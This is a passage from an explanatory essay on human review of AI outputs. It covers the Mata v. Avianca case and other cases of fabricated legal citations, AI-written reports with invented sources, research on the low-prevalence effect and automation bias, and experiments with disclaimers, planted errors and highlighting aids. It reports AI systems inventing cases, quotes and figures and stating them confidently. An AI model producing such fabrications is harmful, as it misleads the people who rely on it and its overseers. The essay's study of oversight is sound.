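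Some cases involve more than a missed check. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a Guardian report on at least 25 cases from 2026, including one in which a police officer used Microsoft's Copilot to prepare a statement for a victim's mother. The officer asked for the version most likely to bring a long sentence and make the judge weep. An accuracy prompt would be poorly suited to someone whose stated aim was persuasion.

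The failure is easiest to trace in one of the earliest cases, *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Hicks recounts that in 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two New York lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Castel's written decision explains what each lawyer did.

Steven Schwartz researched and wrote the brief, but his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed it because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court. LoDuca read it for style and didn't look up any of the cases. The airline's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find several of the cases, and Castel ordered copies. Schwartz and LoDuca then filed the text of supposed court opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

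LoDuca had the citations in front of him but did not verify them, because he trusted a colleague to have checked them. Schwartz's failure is less simple, because he had doubts at some point. He asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was, but this did not verify the case because the citation had also come from ChatGPT. He also admitted that he had entered the citation on a legal website and failed to find the case. He gave too little weight to this outside evidence of an error, which is automation bias in the strict sense.

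After the airline challenged the citations, the main failure was in the last step, acting on the error. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith by avoiding the truth and making misleading statements to the court. He suggested that the case would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem early. A reminder might have prompted LoDuca to look up a case before filing, but by the time copies of the cases were due, both men had already had a much stronger one in the airline's challenge.

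Schwartz said he hadn't known that ChatGPT could invent cases. That excuse was harder for a lawyer to make three years later, when a senior crown prosecutor in England cited an invented case to the High Court. The Cedar Lounge Revolution's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that the reference apparently came from an AI response during an internet search. The prosecutor, or someone working with her, did not look up the case, which would have shown that it didn't exist. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The mistake may not have involved gross carelessness, because many people verify things by searching the internet. When the search page supplies an AI answer, they can feel that they have checked a claim when they have only read another unverified one.

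### Reports and scientific papers

In 2025, an Australian government department published a report that it had paid Deloitte A$439,000 to produce. The report attributed words to a federal judge that she had never written, misspelled her name and cited academic papers that did not exist. Christopher Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, became suspicious when he saw that it credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. A civil servant without his knowledge of the field would have had to look the book up, but that would have taken only a minute or two.

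The KPMG paper mentioned at the start had so many bad references that almost any check would have exposed it. An outside analysis found that only 5 of its 45 citations held up. If a reviewer had picked three at random, the chance that all three were sound would have been

$$\frac{5}{45}\times\frac{4}{44}\times\frac{3}{43} \approx 0.0007$$

or less than one in a thousand. Difficulty in detecting errors therefore can't explain how the paper got out. Either nobody checked even a few of its references, or somebody did and the firm published it anyway. But famous cases are a biased sample. A report with one invented number among sixty sound pages is much harder to catch, and it seldom makes the news.

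In early 2024, the Elsevier journal *Surfaces and Interfaces* published a paper on batteries whose introduction began, "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". Readers needed no outside evidence to see that something was wrong. Scientific papers normally pass through several authors, an editor and peer reviewers. The authors might have added the sentence in a late revision that the reviewers never saw, but it was still there when the paper went to press. Either nobody responsible for the final version read that line carefully, or someone noticed it and left it for somebody else to remove.

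## Finding rare errors: evidence from inspection work

As models improve, reviewers will see fewer papers as faulty as KPMG's and more long runs of correct outputs followed by a single wrong one. Airport screeners and radiologists have worked under similar conditions for decades, and psychologists have measured what they miss.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Error prevalence, the share of reviewed items that contain an error, was therefore 2 to 4 per cent, so a reviewer would see 24 to 49 right answers for each wrong one. The researchers built the test from questions that some model had already failed, so errors on other easy questions may be rarer. The same five models averaged only 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed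 consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question, so a model that answers one question correctly may still get a similar one wrong.

Prevalence also depends on what counts as an item. If each claim in a report has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a report with 60 claims has a 70 per cent chance of containing at least one error. But a person checking such reports claim by claim still finds nothing wrong with 98 per cent of the claims.

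### Missing more when there is less to find

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports the miss rates from that study.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect among radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Cancer remained rare, rising from about 0.3 to about 1 per cent of mammograms, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer.

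The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* gives figures from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item.

| Task | Missed when targets were rare | Missed when targets were more common |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial baggage screening | 30% (targets in 1% of images) | 7% (50%) |
| Mammograms | 30% (about 1%) | 12% (50%) |
| Search game | 73% (items appearing less than 0.15% of the time) | 8% (items appearing more than 1% of the time) |

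The radiologists missed 15 of the inserted cancers at work. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were detectable. But the two settings differed in more than how rare cancers were. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because people should try harder when they believe a patient's health is at stake. The radiologists may still have been more tired or hurried in the clinic than in a research session.

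Some kinds of item appeared in the game less often than others, and players missed the rarest kinds even though they were constantly finding other items. A reviewer who regularly corrects an assistant's clumsy phrasing might likewise miss a figure that the assistant occasionally invents.

### A stricter threshold and a shorter search

A leading explanation of the effect involves two thresholds: how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target, and how long they search before concluding that nothing is there. When targets are rare, people may demand more evidence, stop sooner, or do both. A reviewer might therefore see an odd figure and decide it is probably fine, or stop before reaching the page it is on.

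*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion, which corresponds to the first threshold, rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift was not reliably smaller for professionals than for novices. The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

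These measures don't cleanly separate the two thresholds. Someone who stops early misses more targets but also raises fewer false alarms, which can look like a stricter threshold. Eye tracking separates them more clearly. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in earlier eye-tracking studies, people often never looked directly at the rare targets they missed. When they did look at one, they were more likely to dismiss it than if targets had been common.

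When errors are rare, it often makes sense for reviewers to be more certain before flagging an output. Suppose a reviewer flags 70 per cent of wrong outputs and 10 per cent of right ones. If half of the outputs are wrong, seven in eight flags are justified. If 2 per cent are wrong, only one in eight is justified, even though the reviewer is just as skilled. Raising the threshold for flagging reduces false alarms but lets more errors through.

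Caruso and colleagues found that people's thresholds shifted more when they learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. Feedback on an AI assistant that is nearly always right could have the same effect on reviewers. Most office reviewers get no such feedback, so laboratory studies that provide it may overstate how much these reviewers' thresholds shift.

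Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help, because rarity biases them all in the same direction. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10 per cent were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1 per cent of them on average, and the majority verdict of seven people missed even more. If each person independently catches an error with probability $p$, a majority of three catches it with probability

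$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

which is lower than $p$ whenever $p$ is below one half. If each reviewer catches 30 per cent of errors, a majority of three catches about 22 per cent. An organisation could instead act whenever any one of the three objects. That would catch about 66 per cent, at the price of many more false alarms, but the gain would be smaller if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

### Losing attention over time

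Reviewers may also get worse at finding errors as a session goes on. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 16 per cent of these in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second, with little change after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

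Mackworth's volunteers could miss a signal by looking away for a second. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening, the image stays up until the expert moves on. An AI-written report also stays on the screen, so a reviewer whose mind has drifted can reread the page if they notice the lapse.

Dewis and colleagues tested whether mind wandering contributes to the low-prevalence effect. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10 or 50 per cent of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked them whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect.

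This resembles the inattention account of sharing, since people missed targets they could have found if they had been concentrating. But the study relied on people's own reports of mind wandering and did not control whose mind wandered. Mind wandering also made people slower to say that no T was present, whereas low prevalence generally makes them faster, so mind wandering can't fully explain the effect of low prevalence.

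Loss of attention may also partly explain why Anthropic's testers were less likely to refuse the dangerous command late in a session. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that organisations split long oversight tasks into shifts and rotate staff between tasks. It also suggests tracking whether reviewers disagree with an agent less over time. A fall in disagreement could mean that reviewers have stopped checking or that the agent has improved.

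### When a machine does part of the watching

In an early experiment on automation bias, reported in 1999 by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored the gauges of a simple flight simulator. Some had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was usually right, and students could check it against the gauges, which were always accurate.

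When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without the aid. The researchers called these missed events errors of omission. Students also made errors of commission, following the aid's recommendation about two-thirds of the time when the gauges contradicted it. Software that highlights doubtful passages in an AI draft could cause both kinds of error. A reviewer might skip an invented figure because the software didn't highlight it, or delete a correct figure because it was highlighted.

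Skitka, Mosier and colleagues then tested whether a second crew member would help. Two-person crews made both kinds of error about as often as people working alone. Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. The training result is discouraging for the awareness duty in the EU's AI Act, because an overseer who knows about the bias may question a strange recommendation but still miss what the machine left out.

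Accountability helped under some conditions. In another experiment, published in 2000, students made fewer errors of both kinds when they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Having to justify something else, such as their response times, did not reduce errors. In an earlier simulator study of 25 professional pilots, telling them they would be held accountable made no difference, but whatever they had been told, pilots who felt more accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The pilot result is only a correlation, and careful pilots may simply feel more responsible. The student experiment suggests that holding reviewers accountable for their turnaround times won't help them catch more errors.

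### Planting errors on purpose

When an airport screener misses a real weapon, the screener and the airport may never find out. Many countries therefore require Threat Image Projection, a system described in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). It inserts an image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a traveller's bag, and screeners who spot it learn that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

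These images are seeded errors, like the dangerous command in Anthropic's test. Auditors can use them to tell whether a reviewer who rarely objects is missing errors or has few to find. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely audit radiologists by inserting such cases, although for their study they had to invent patients' names and records and keep the cases out of official reports.

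Seeding may also improve detection. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which airport screeners examined five sets of bags, with many banned objects only in the fourth. The screeners were better at finding the objects in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms.

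Becker and colleagues instead spread the extra targets through the task. In one of their experiments, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. The seeded targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent without significantly increasing false alarms. But the researchers added one seeded target for every three real searches, which doubled the share of searches containing a target from 20 to 40 per cent, and few offices would plant that many errors in their own documents.

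In another experiment, where every seeded target was of one kind, the benefit did not extend to the other kind. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at letters resembling the target they had seen most often, and that seeding did not make them examine more letters. Reviewers who are tested only with wrong dates may therefore get better at finding wrong dates but not invented sources.

Epping and colleagues tested a similar method on a commercial platform where people label medical images. In the unlabelled images, 20 per cent of the cells were cancerous. People also labelled images with known answers, mixed in with the others, and received feedback on those. They missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images when half of the known images showed cancerous cells than when 20 per cent did. This fits the idea that feedback teaches people what to expect. Including more errors among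 the known cases may therefore allow feedback without teaching people that errors are rare.

Inserting test cases isn't always the best use of reviewers' time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

### Estimating the errors that got through

Even if seeding doesn't improve detection, an organisation can use it to estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. Suppose it plants 30 errors among 1,000 AI summaries, and its reviewers catch 21 of them. Their detection rate is about 70 per cent. If they also find 14 real errors, the estimated number of real errors is

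$$\frac{14}{21/30} = 20$$

so about 6 were missed.

The estimate is rough because it relies on only 30 seeded errors. The 95 per cent interval for the detection rate runs from about 52 to 83 per cent, which alone would put the number of missed errors between about 3 and 13. Chance variation in how many real errors the reviewers found adds further uncertainty. Measuring a 70 per cent detection rate to within 5 points would take more than 300 seeded errors.

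The calculation also assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. If reviewers catch 70 per cent of the planted errors but only half of the real ones, the 14 real errors they found are half of 28, so they missed 14 instead of 6. An employee who plants errors by changing a few numbers may produce mistakes that are easier to spot than those of a language model, whose errors tend to be plausible. Planting 30 errors in this example also raises the error rate from 2 to nearly 5 per cent, so reviewers may do worse once the planting stops.

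Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, shows how much detection can depend on the type of error. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI review tools. The best tool found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the tools found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper. An audit that planted only false statements would have missed this weakness. Litvak says nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

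### Tests on AI outputs

People reviewing AI outputs also miss many planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors and did about as badly on omissions as on false statements.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10 per cent of the correct assessments. About a quarter of their ratings concerned planted errors, a far higher prevalence than in Kelly and colleagues' test, so they might catch an even smaller share in ordinary use if errors are rarer there. They also often disagreed with a wrong assessment but left their own rating of the video unchanged, failing to act on an error they had detected.

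People can also miss errors for reasons other than rarity. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. They were often highly confident when they missed one. Some had run generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others had misread evidence of it.

None of these experiments tested whether people miss more AI errors when errors are rarer. The closest evidence comes from an AI reviewer. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had a model check drafts, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When the model was told that the drafting AI made errors a tenth as often as it really did, it checked seven fewer figures per draft on average. It passed a wrong figure in 22.5 per cent of the drafts, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The reviewer was a single model with instructions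 about costs, so the result is weak evidence about people, but it shows that a mistaken belief about prevalence alone can make a reviewer check far less.

A reviewer with accurate beliefs may also miss a larger share of errors as they become rarer. Lijo extends the cost rule for checking to the question of how long to look. In his model, a reviewer keeps looking until the remaining risk is too small to justify more time. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 and missing it costs 600, the reviewer should stop once the chance of an undetected error falls to

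$$\frac{5}{600-10} \approx 0.85 \text{ per cent}$$

This limit does not depend on how good the AI is. If 10 per cent of drafts are wrong, the reviewer misses about 8 per cent of the errors. If only 2 per cent are wrong, the reviewer misses about 42 per cent of them, but the number of faulty drafts that get through is the same, between eight and nine per thousand drafts. A rising miss rate therefore does not by itself prove that reviewers have become careless.

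If the AI's error rate is below 0.85 per cent, the reviewer in this example should stop checking. But to establish with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is that low, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind thoroughly and find no errors.

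## Trials of ways to make people check AI outputs better

Reviewers can fail at any of the four steps, and an aid that helps with one may not help with the others. Researchers have tested aids for considering, verifying and detecting, mostly in short online experiments. A good aid must reduce overreliance without increasing underreliance.

### Disclaimers and reminders

The closest thing to an accuracy prompt in most AI products is the notice under the chat window that the assistant can make mistakes. It has the same practical advantages as an accuracy prompt, but it is a statement about the AI rather than a request for people to judge a claim for themselves. Users may also stop noticing it because it is always there.

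*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested a notice of this kind on 419 Americans. Each participant read 18 questions with answers written by ChatGPT. Six answers were accurate, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained blatant ones, such as changing "white" to "a brilliant shade of neon green". About half the participants saw a notice beside every answer that it "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Participants rated each answer's accuracy and could like, dislike or share it.

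The notice lowered belief in both kinds of fabricated answer and had no significant effect on belief in accurate ones, so it didn't simply make people more suspicious of all answers. But its effect was small, at 0.02 on an effect-size scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for the degree of fabrication.

The notice also did not reduce sharing, which is what accuracy prompts are meant to change. People who saw it clicked "dislike" more often, but they liked and shared answers about as often as people who didn't. Participants apparently rated each answer's accuracy just after deciding what to do with it. If so, both groups were thinking about accuracy throughout, so the notice could have little further effect.

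*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared a permanent disclaimer with two more elaborate aids. One highlighted the parts of an AI's answer where the model's uncertainty was high. The other, called an implicit answer, gave advice that pointed towards a conclusion but left people to work it out. Participants answered questions from the law school admission test and made numerical estimates.

On the law-school questions, only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance, by reducing both overreliance and underreliance. Highlighting and implicit answers made people more likely to keep their own right answers when the AI was wrong. They also seemed to make people follow the AI less when it was right, although that decrease was not statistically significant. On the estimates in the same experiment, none of the aids, including the disclaimer, improved appropriate reliance, and highlighting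 made people reluctant to adopt the AI's figure in full even when it was good.

Other trials of warnings have been less encouraging. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they reviewed. In one of their studies, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false claims.

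Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in telling people where an AI tends to fail, which helped them detect errors in three kinds of task. A notice telling the employee to look up every figure in the report would at least direct her to the right place. It would also suit the survey respondents who wanted to know how to check, not just that they should. But none of the studies in the review compared warnings about different kinds of content, so it is still a guess that naming figures or citations works better.

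None of the review's 18 studies tested an accuracy prompt like those in the headline experiments, either. Disclaimers are an imperfect substitute because, while they may direct attention to accuracy, they also tell people that the AI is fallible, which can raise their estimate of how often it is wrong. In a direct test, researchers would ask some reviewers, but not others, to judge the accuracy of one unrelated sentence before starting work, without telling them anything about the AI's reliability. They would then compare how many right and wrong outputs each group rejected.

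### Making people do some of the work

A cognitive forcing function is a step in an interface that makes people think before they can accept an output, such as giving their own answer first. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, which use checklists for this purpose. Medicine also has rules that require doctors to consider an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

The standard reference for using such steps with AI is a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, in which people made decisions about nutrition with AI suggestions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report that the experiment's forcing functions reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. The designs that reduced it most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. That makes them hard to use in practice, because office workers can click through a step they dislike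 or complain until somebody removes it.

Ghosh and colleagues tried forcing functions on longer work. They had 214 people use an AI for five writing tasks, such as reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, the AI showed a plan of the steps it would take and then a draft based on the plan. The researchers planted one error in each of three plans, for example by leaving out an essential step, and carried each error into the matching draft.

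Participants rated how ready the output was, went through a forcing function and rated it again. In the forcing function, one group had to say what the AI had assumed when it chose a step in its plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed. Some did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". After the second rating, participants wrote feedback, which the researchers used to judge whether they had accepted a faulty output or rejected a sound one.

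The group that considered the AI's assumptions had the lowest rates of both overreliance and underreliance. The only significant difference in overreliance was between this group and the what-if group, which had the highest rate. Neither differed significantly from the control group, which had a "Proceed" button instead of a question. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance without increasing mental effort, but the experiment shows only that it led to less overreliance than the what-if question.

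An adjusted analysis in the appendix reverses the main result. It puts accuracy at 33 per cent for the assumptions group, 52 per cent for the control group and 58 per cent for the what-if group. The researchers probably swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, because the analysis also shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, whereas the main results show them doing worse. Until somebody corrects it, the analysis is poor evidence for or against the main result.

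Participants' opinions didn't help much in choosing between the designs. People who answered both questions found the exercise most helpful for giving feedback, but they didn't catch significantly more errors.

The interviews with 12 other people suggest how a forcing function might work on AI-written text. To answer the questions, participants often went back to the source material, including some who had barely looked at it before. One noticed that the AI's plan seemed to assume access to information that the source did not contain. In that case, the question led the participant to check the plan against the source, which matters more for catching a hidden factual error than thinking harder about the draft.

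Giving her own answer first would not help the employee with the invented sales figure, because she has no idea how far sales fell. A better step might be to make her paste in the sentence from the market report that supports each figure before she can forward the summary. She would look for the 14 per cent and not find it. But if the summary had 20 figures and each took a minute to find, the step would add 20 minutes, and she would have a strong incentive to paste in the nearest plausible sentence. Neither of these experiments tested a step like this or changed what people gained by being right, as the puzzle experiment did with pay and feedback.

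### An assistant that admits doubt

Instead of giving a disclaimer that applies equally to every answer, an assistant can express doubt about particular answers, which might help people decide which ones to check.

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

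| Wording of the AI's answers | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected right answers | Questions answered correctly | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt expressed | 33.0% | 11.5% | 63.9% | 2.13 |
| Impersonal doubt on half | 40.1% | 11.3% | 67.9% | 2.03 |
| First-person doubt on half | 47.8% | 9.8% | 72.8% | 2.10 |
| No AI | – | – | 74.2% | 1.57 |

The first-person wording significantly improved overall accuracy, while the smaller gain from the impersonal wording could be due to chance. The breakdown into right and wrong answers suggests that the first-person wording reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers had not planned that analysis.

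This is surprising because the researchers added the wording at random, so it appeared as often on right answers as on wrong ones. It seems to have worked partly by prompting people to check answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34 per cent of the answers that expressed doubt and 23 per cent of the others. They also rejected 43.6 per cent of the wrong answers that expressed no doubt, compared with 33.0 per cent in the group that never saw expressions of doubt. Expressing doubt in some answers may therefore make people warier of everything an assistant tells them.

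Participants who received AI answers said they had used the linked sources for about two-thirds of the questions, but they opened a link for only about a third. Some had apparently read only the titles of the links.

Expressing doubt also makes people reject more right answers. In the impersonal group, people rejected about 17 per cent of the right answers that expressed doubt and 5 per cent of those that didn't. The first-person wording also made people less willing to use the system in future, so a developer that adopted it might lose customers to a competitor whose system sounds more confident. Both problems would be smaller if doubt appeared mainly in wrong answers, but models usually state hallucinations with confidence.

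People without the AI were the most accurate and the fastest, because the AI was wrong half the time. If it had been wrong 5 per cent of the time and people had behaved the same way, the first-person group would have answered about 88 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with about 77 per cent for people without the AI.

### Sources and explanations

Many assistants now explain their answers and link to sources, and both features might help people check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the two had different effects. The researchers asked 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. An AI answered every question and got half of them wrong. Some answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could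 open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search elsewhere.

| What came with the AI's answer | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | 58 seconds |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | 64 seconds |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 79 seconds |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 82 seconds |

Explanations made people accept more correct answers, but also more incorrect ones. Sources made people accept more correct answers and fewer incorrect ones. When the AI gave both explanations and sources, people rejected only slightly more incorrect answers than when it gave neither.

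When the AI gave no explanation or sources, people rejected its right answers more often than its wrong ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own, so the AI's wrong answers were often the ones people would have guessed. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source link, and only 45 opened one for every answer that had links. When people opened a link, they rejected 37.0 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 24.2 per cent when they did not. More careful people may be more likely to open links, so this comparison probably overstates how much the links helped.

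The figures also show that getting more people to verify has limits. People rejected about 27 per cent of all the wrong answers with links. Those who opened a link rejected 37 per cent, even though the sources were real and generally accurate. If everyone had opened a link and done as well, people would still have accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers.

Three of the AI's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the AI claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People noticed some of the contradictions, but they still accepted 69.7 per cent of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of the wrong answers with consistent ones.

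### Showing people the evidence

If people rarely open links, an interface can put the evidence next to the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared three ways to do this. Their 162 participants each judged 15 pieces of information that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30 per cent of the pieces were wrong.

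One group had the full article. Another had the three paragraphs that a search program, by comparing words, had picked as the best match for the AI's answer. A third had an AI-written explanation. The researchers excluded articles for which participants had not opened enough of this material, so the results mostly show how well people detected errors once they had looked at the evidence.

Irons and colleagues give each group's accuracy and the share of answers it accepted. With 30 per cent of the answers wrong, the share of wrong answers that people rejected, $H$, follows from these two figures:

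$$H = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{acceptance} + 0.3}{0.6}$$

| Evidence provided | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% | about 9% | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% | about 16% | 33 |
| AI explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% | about 2% | 25 |

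Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but they made very different kinds of mistake. People with AI explanations missed about 60 per cent of the errors, more than twice as many as people with the full article. They were just as confident in their judgements and trusted the AI that had produced the answers more.

The explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers. Applying the signal detection formulas to the group averages gives a sensitivity, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, of about 2.0 with the full article, 1.9 with the paragraphs and 1.8 with the explanations. The criterion, or amount of evidence people wanted before rejecting an answer, was about 0.4 with the full article, 0.1 with the paragraphs and 1.2 with the explanations.

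The explanations were one-sided because Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead. Participants, however, believed that a different AI was checking whether the answer was correct. The result is therefore a reason for caution about using one model to justify another's answers. A model instructed to look for errors might help more. Presenting arguments for both answers would also avoid one-sidedness, but it did not significantly improve overall accuracy in the earlier experiment.

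The groups were about equally accurate when the answer was a place or a piece of technology, but when it was a list or a summary, people with the full article did better than those with explanations. They also seemed to do better than those with the three paragraphs, though that difference was not significant.

If the employee sees only selected paragraphs and none of them mentions a 14 per cent fall, the figure could still be elsewhere in the report. This may be why people given only selected paragraphs rejected more right answers than people given the full article. Irons and colleagues suggest that the people with selected paragraphs tended to reject whatever they could not confirm.

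Such caution wastes a lot of time when errors are rare. Suppose an AI extracts 1,000 facts, 20 of them wrong, and reviewers behave as these participants did. With the full article, they would catch about 15 errors and reject about 90 right answers. With the paragraphs, they would catch about 16 errors and reject about 155 right answers. Using the paragraphs would save roughly three and a half hours on the first check, but reviewers could easily lose more than that redoing the extra 65 or so right answers they rejected.

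### Highlighting likely errors

Paragraphs and explanations help people judge an answer once they have decided to check it. Highlighting can also show them where to look in a long text. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a field experiment by researchers from MIT and the consultancy Accenture. The participants were 140 Accenture research professionals, according to *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024), a commentary by the firm's chief responsible AI officer.

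The participants had 70 hours to write two summaries of company profiles. They received ChatGPT drafts and could use as much of them as they liked, along with any other sources. One group received the drafts as plain text. For another, the researchers highlighted likely errors in orange and listed missing information in blue. A third group saw these markings and also purple highlights on statements that matched trusted sources.

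Compared with plain text, highlighting reduced missed errors by about 24 per cent in the first summary but only about 9 per cent in the second.

Highlighting had a larger effect on omissions. People with plain text noticed 17 per cent of them, compared with 54 per cent in the group with orange and blue markings and 48 per cent in the group with all three. Omissions are hard to find because they aren't in the draft, but with a list of missing items, readers only have to decide what to add.

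Adding purple highlighting to the orange and blue seems to have been a mistake. The group that saw all three colours took 43 per cent longer than the plain-text group on the first summary and 61 per cent longer on the second, without noticing more omissions than the group with only orange and blue. MIT Sloan Management Review reports no significant increase in time for the orange-and-blue group, but with fewer than 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase.

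The results probably show highlighting at its best, because the tool was hypothetical and the researchers produced the markings with a mixture of software and human judgement. Real software would miss more errors and mark more correct statements. The article also doesn't report how often people changed or deleted correct statements, so we can't tell whether the highlighting increased underreliance.

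Participants who saw highlighting were no more likely to report that they had become better aware of which errors to look for. Gosline, an MIT researcher who worked on the experiment, regards this as a sign of overconfidence (quoted in Stackpole, *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*). A simpler explanation is that highlighting can point out an error without teaching people how to find the next one, in which case the participants' answers were accurate.

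### When the aid misses an error

The researchers in the Accenture experiment also left some planted errors unhighlighted, but the article gives no separate result for these. These errors matter because people may read unmarked text less carefully once they expect software to find errors, much as the students in the flight simulator experiment missed many events that their automated aid failed to announce.

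Suppose software highlights a share $s$ of the errors in a draft. If reviewers catch a share $h$ of the highlighted errors and a share $u$ of the others, the share they catch overall is

$$sh + (1-s)u$$

Suppose reviewers catch half of all errors without help. With software that highlights errors, they catch 90 per cent of those it highlights but only 20 per cent of those it misses. If it highlights 80 per cent of errors, they catch 76 per cent overall. If it highlights 40 per cent, they catch 48 per cent, slightly fewer than without it. The software has to highlight more than about 43 per cent of the errors to help.

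These numbers are invented, but an employer could measure the real ones by planting errors, only some of which the software highlights. The employer would need to count the two kinds separately, because an aid can raise the total caught while making reviewers worse at finding the errors the software misses, which may be the more serious ones.

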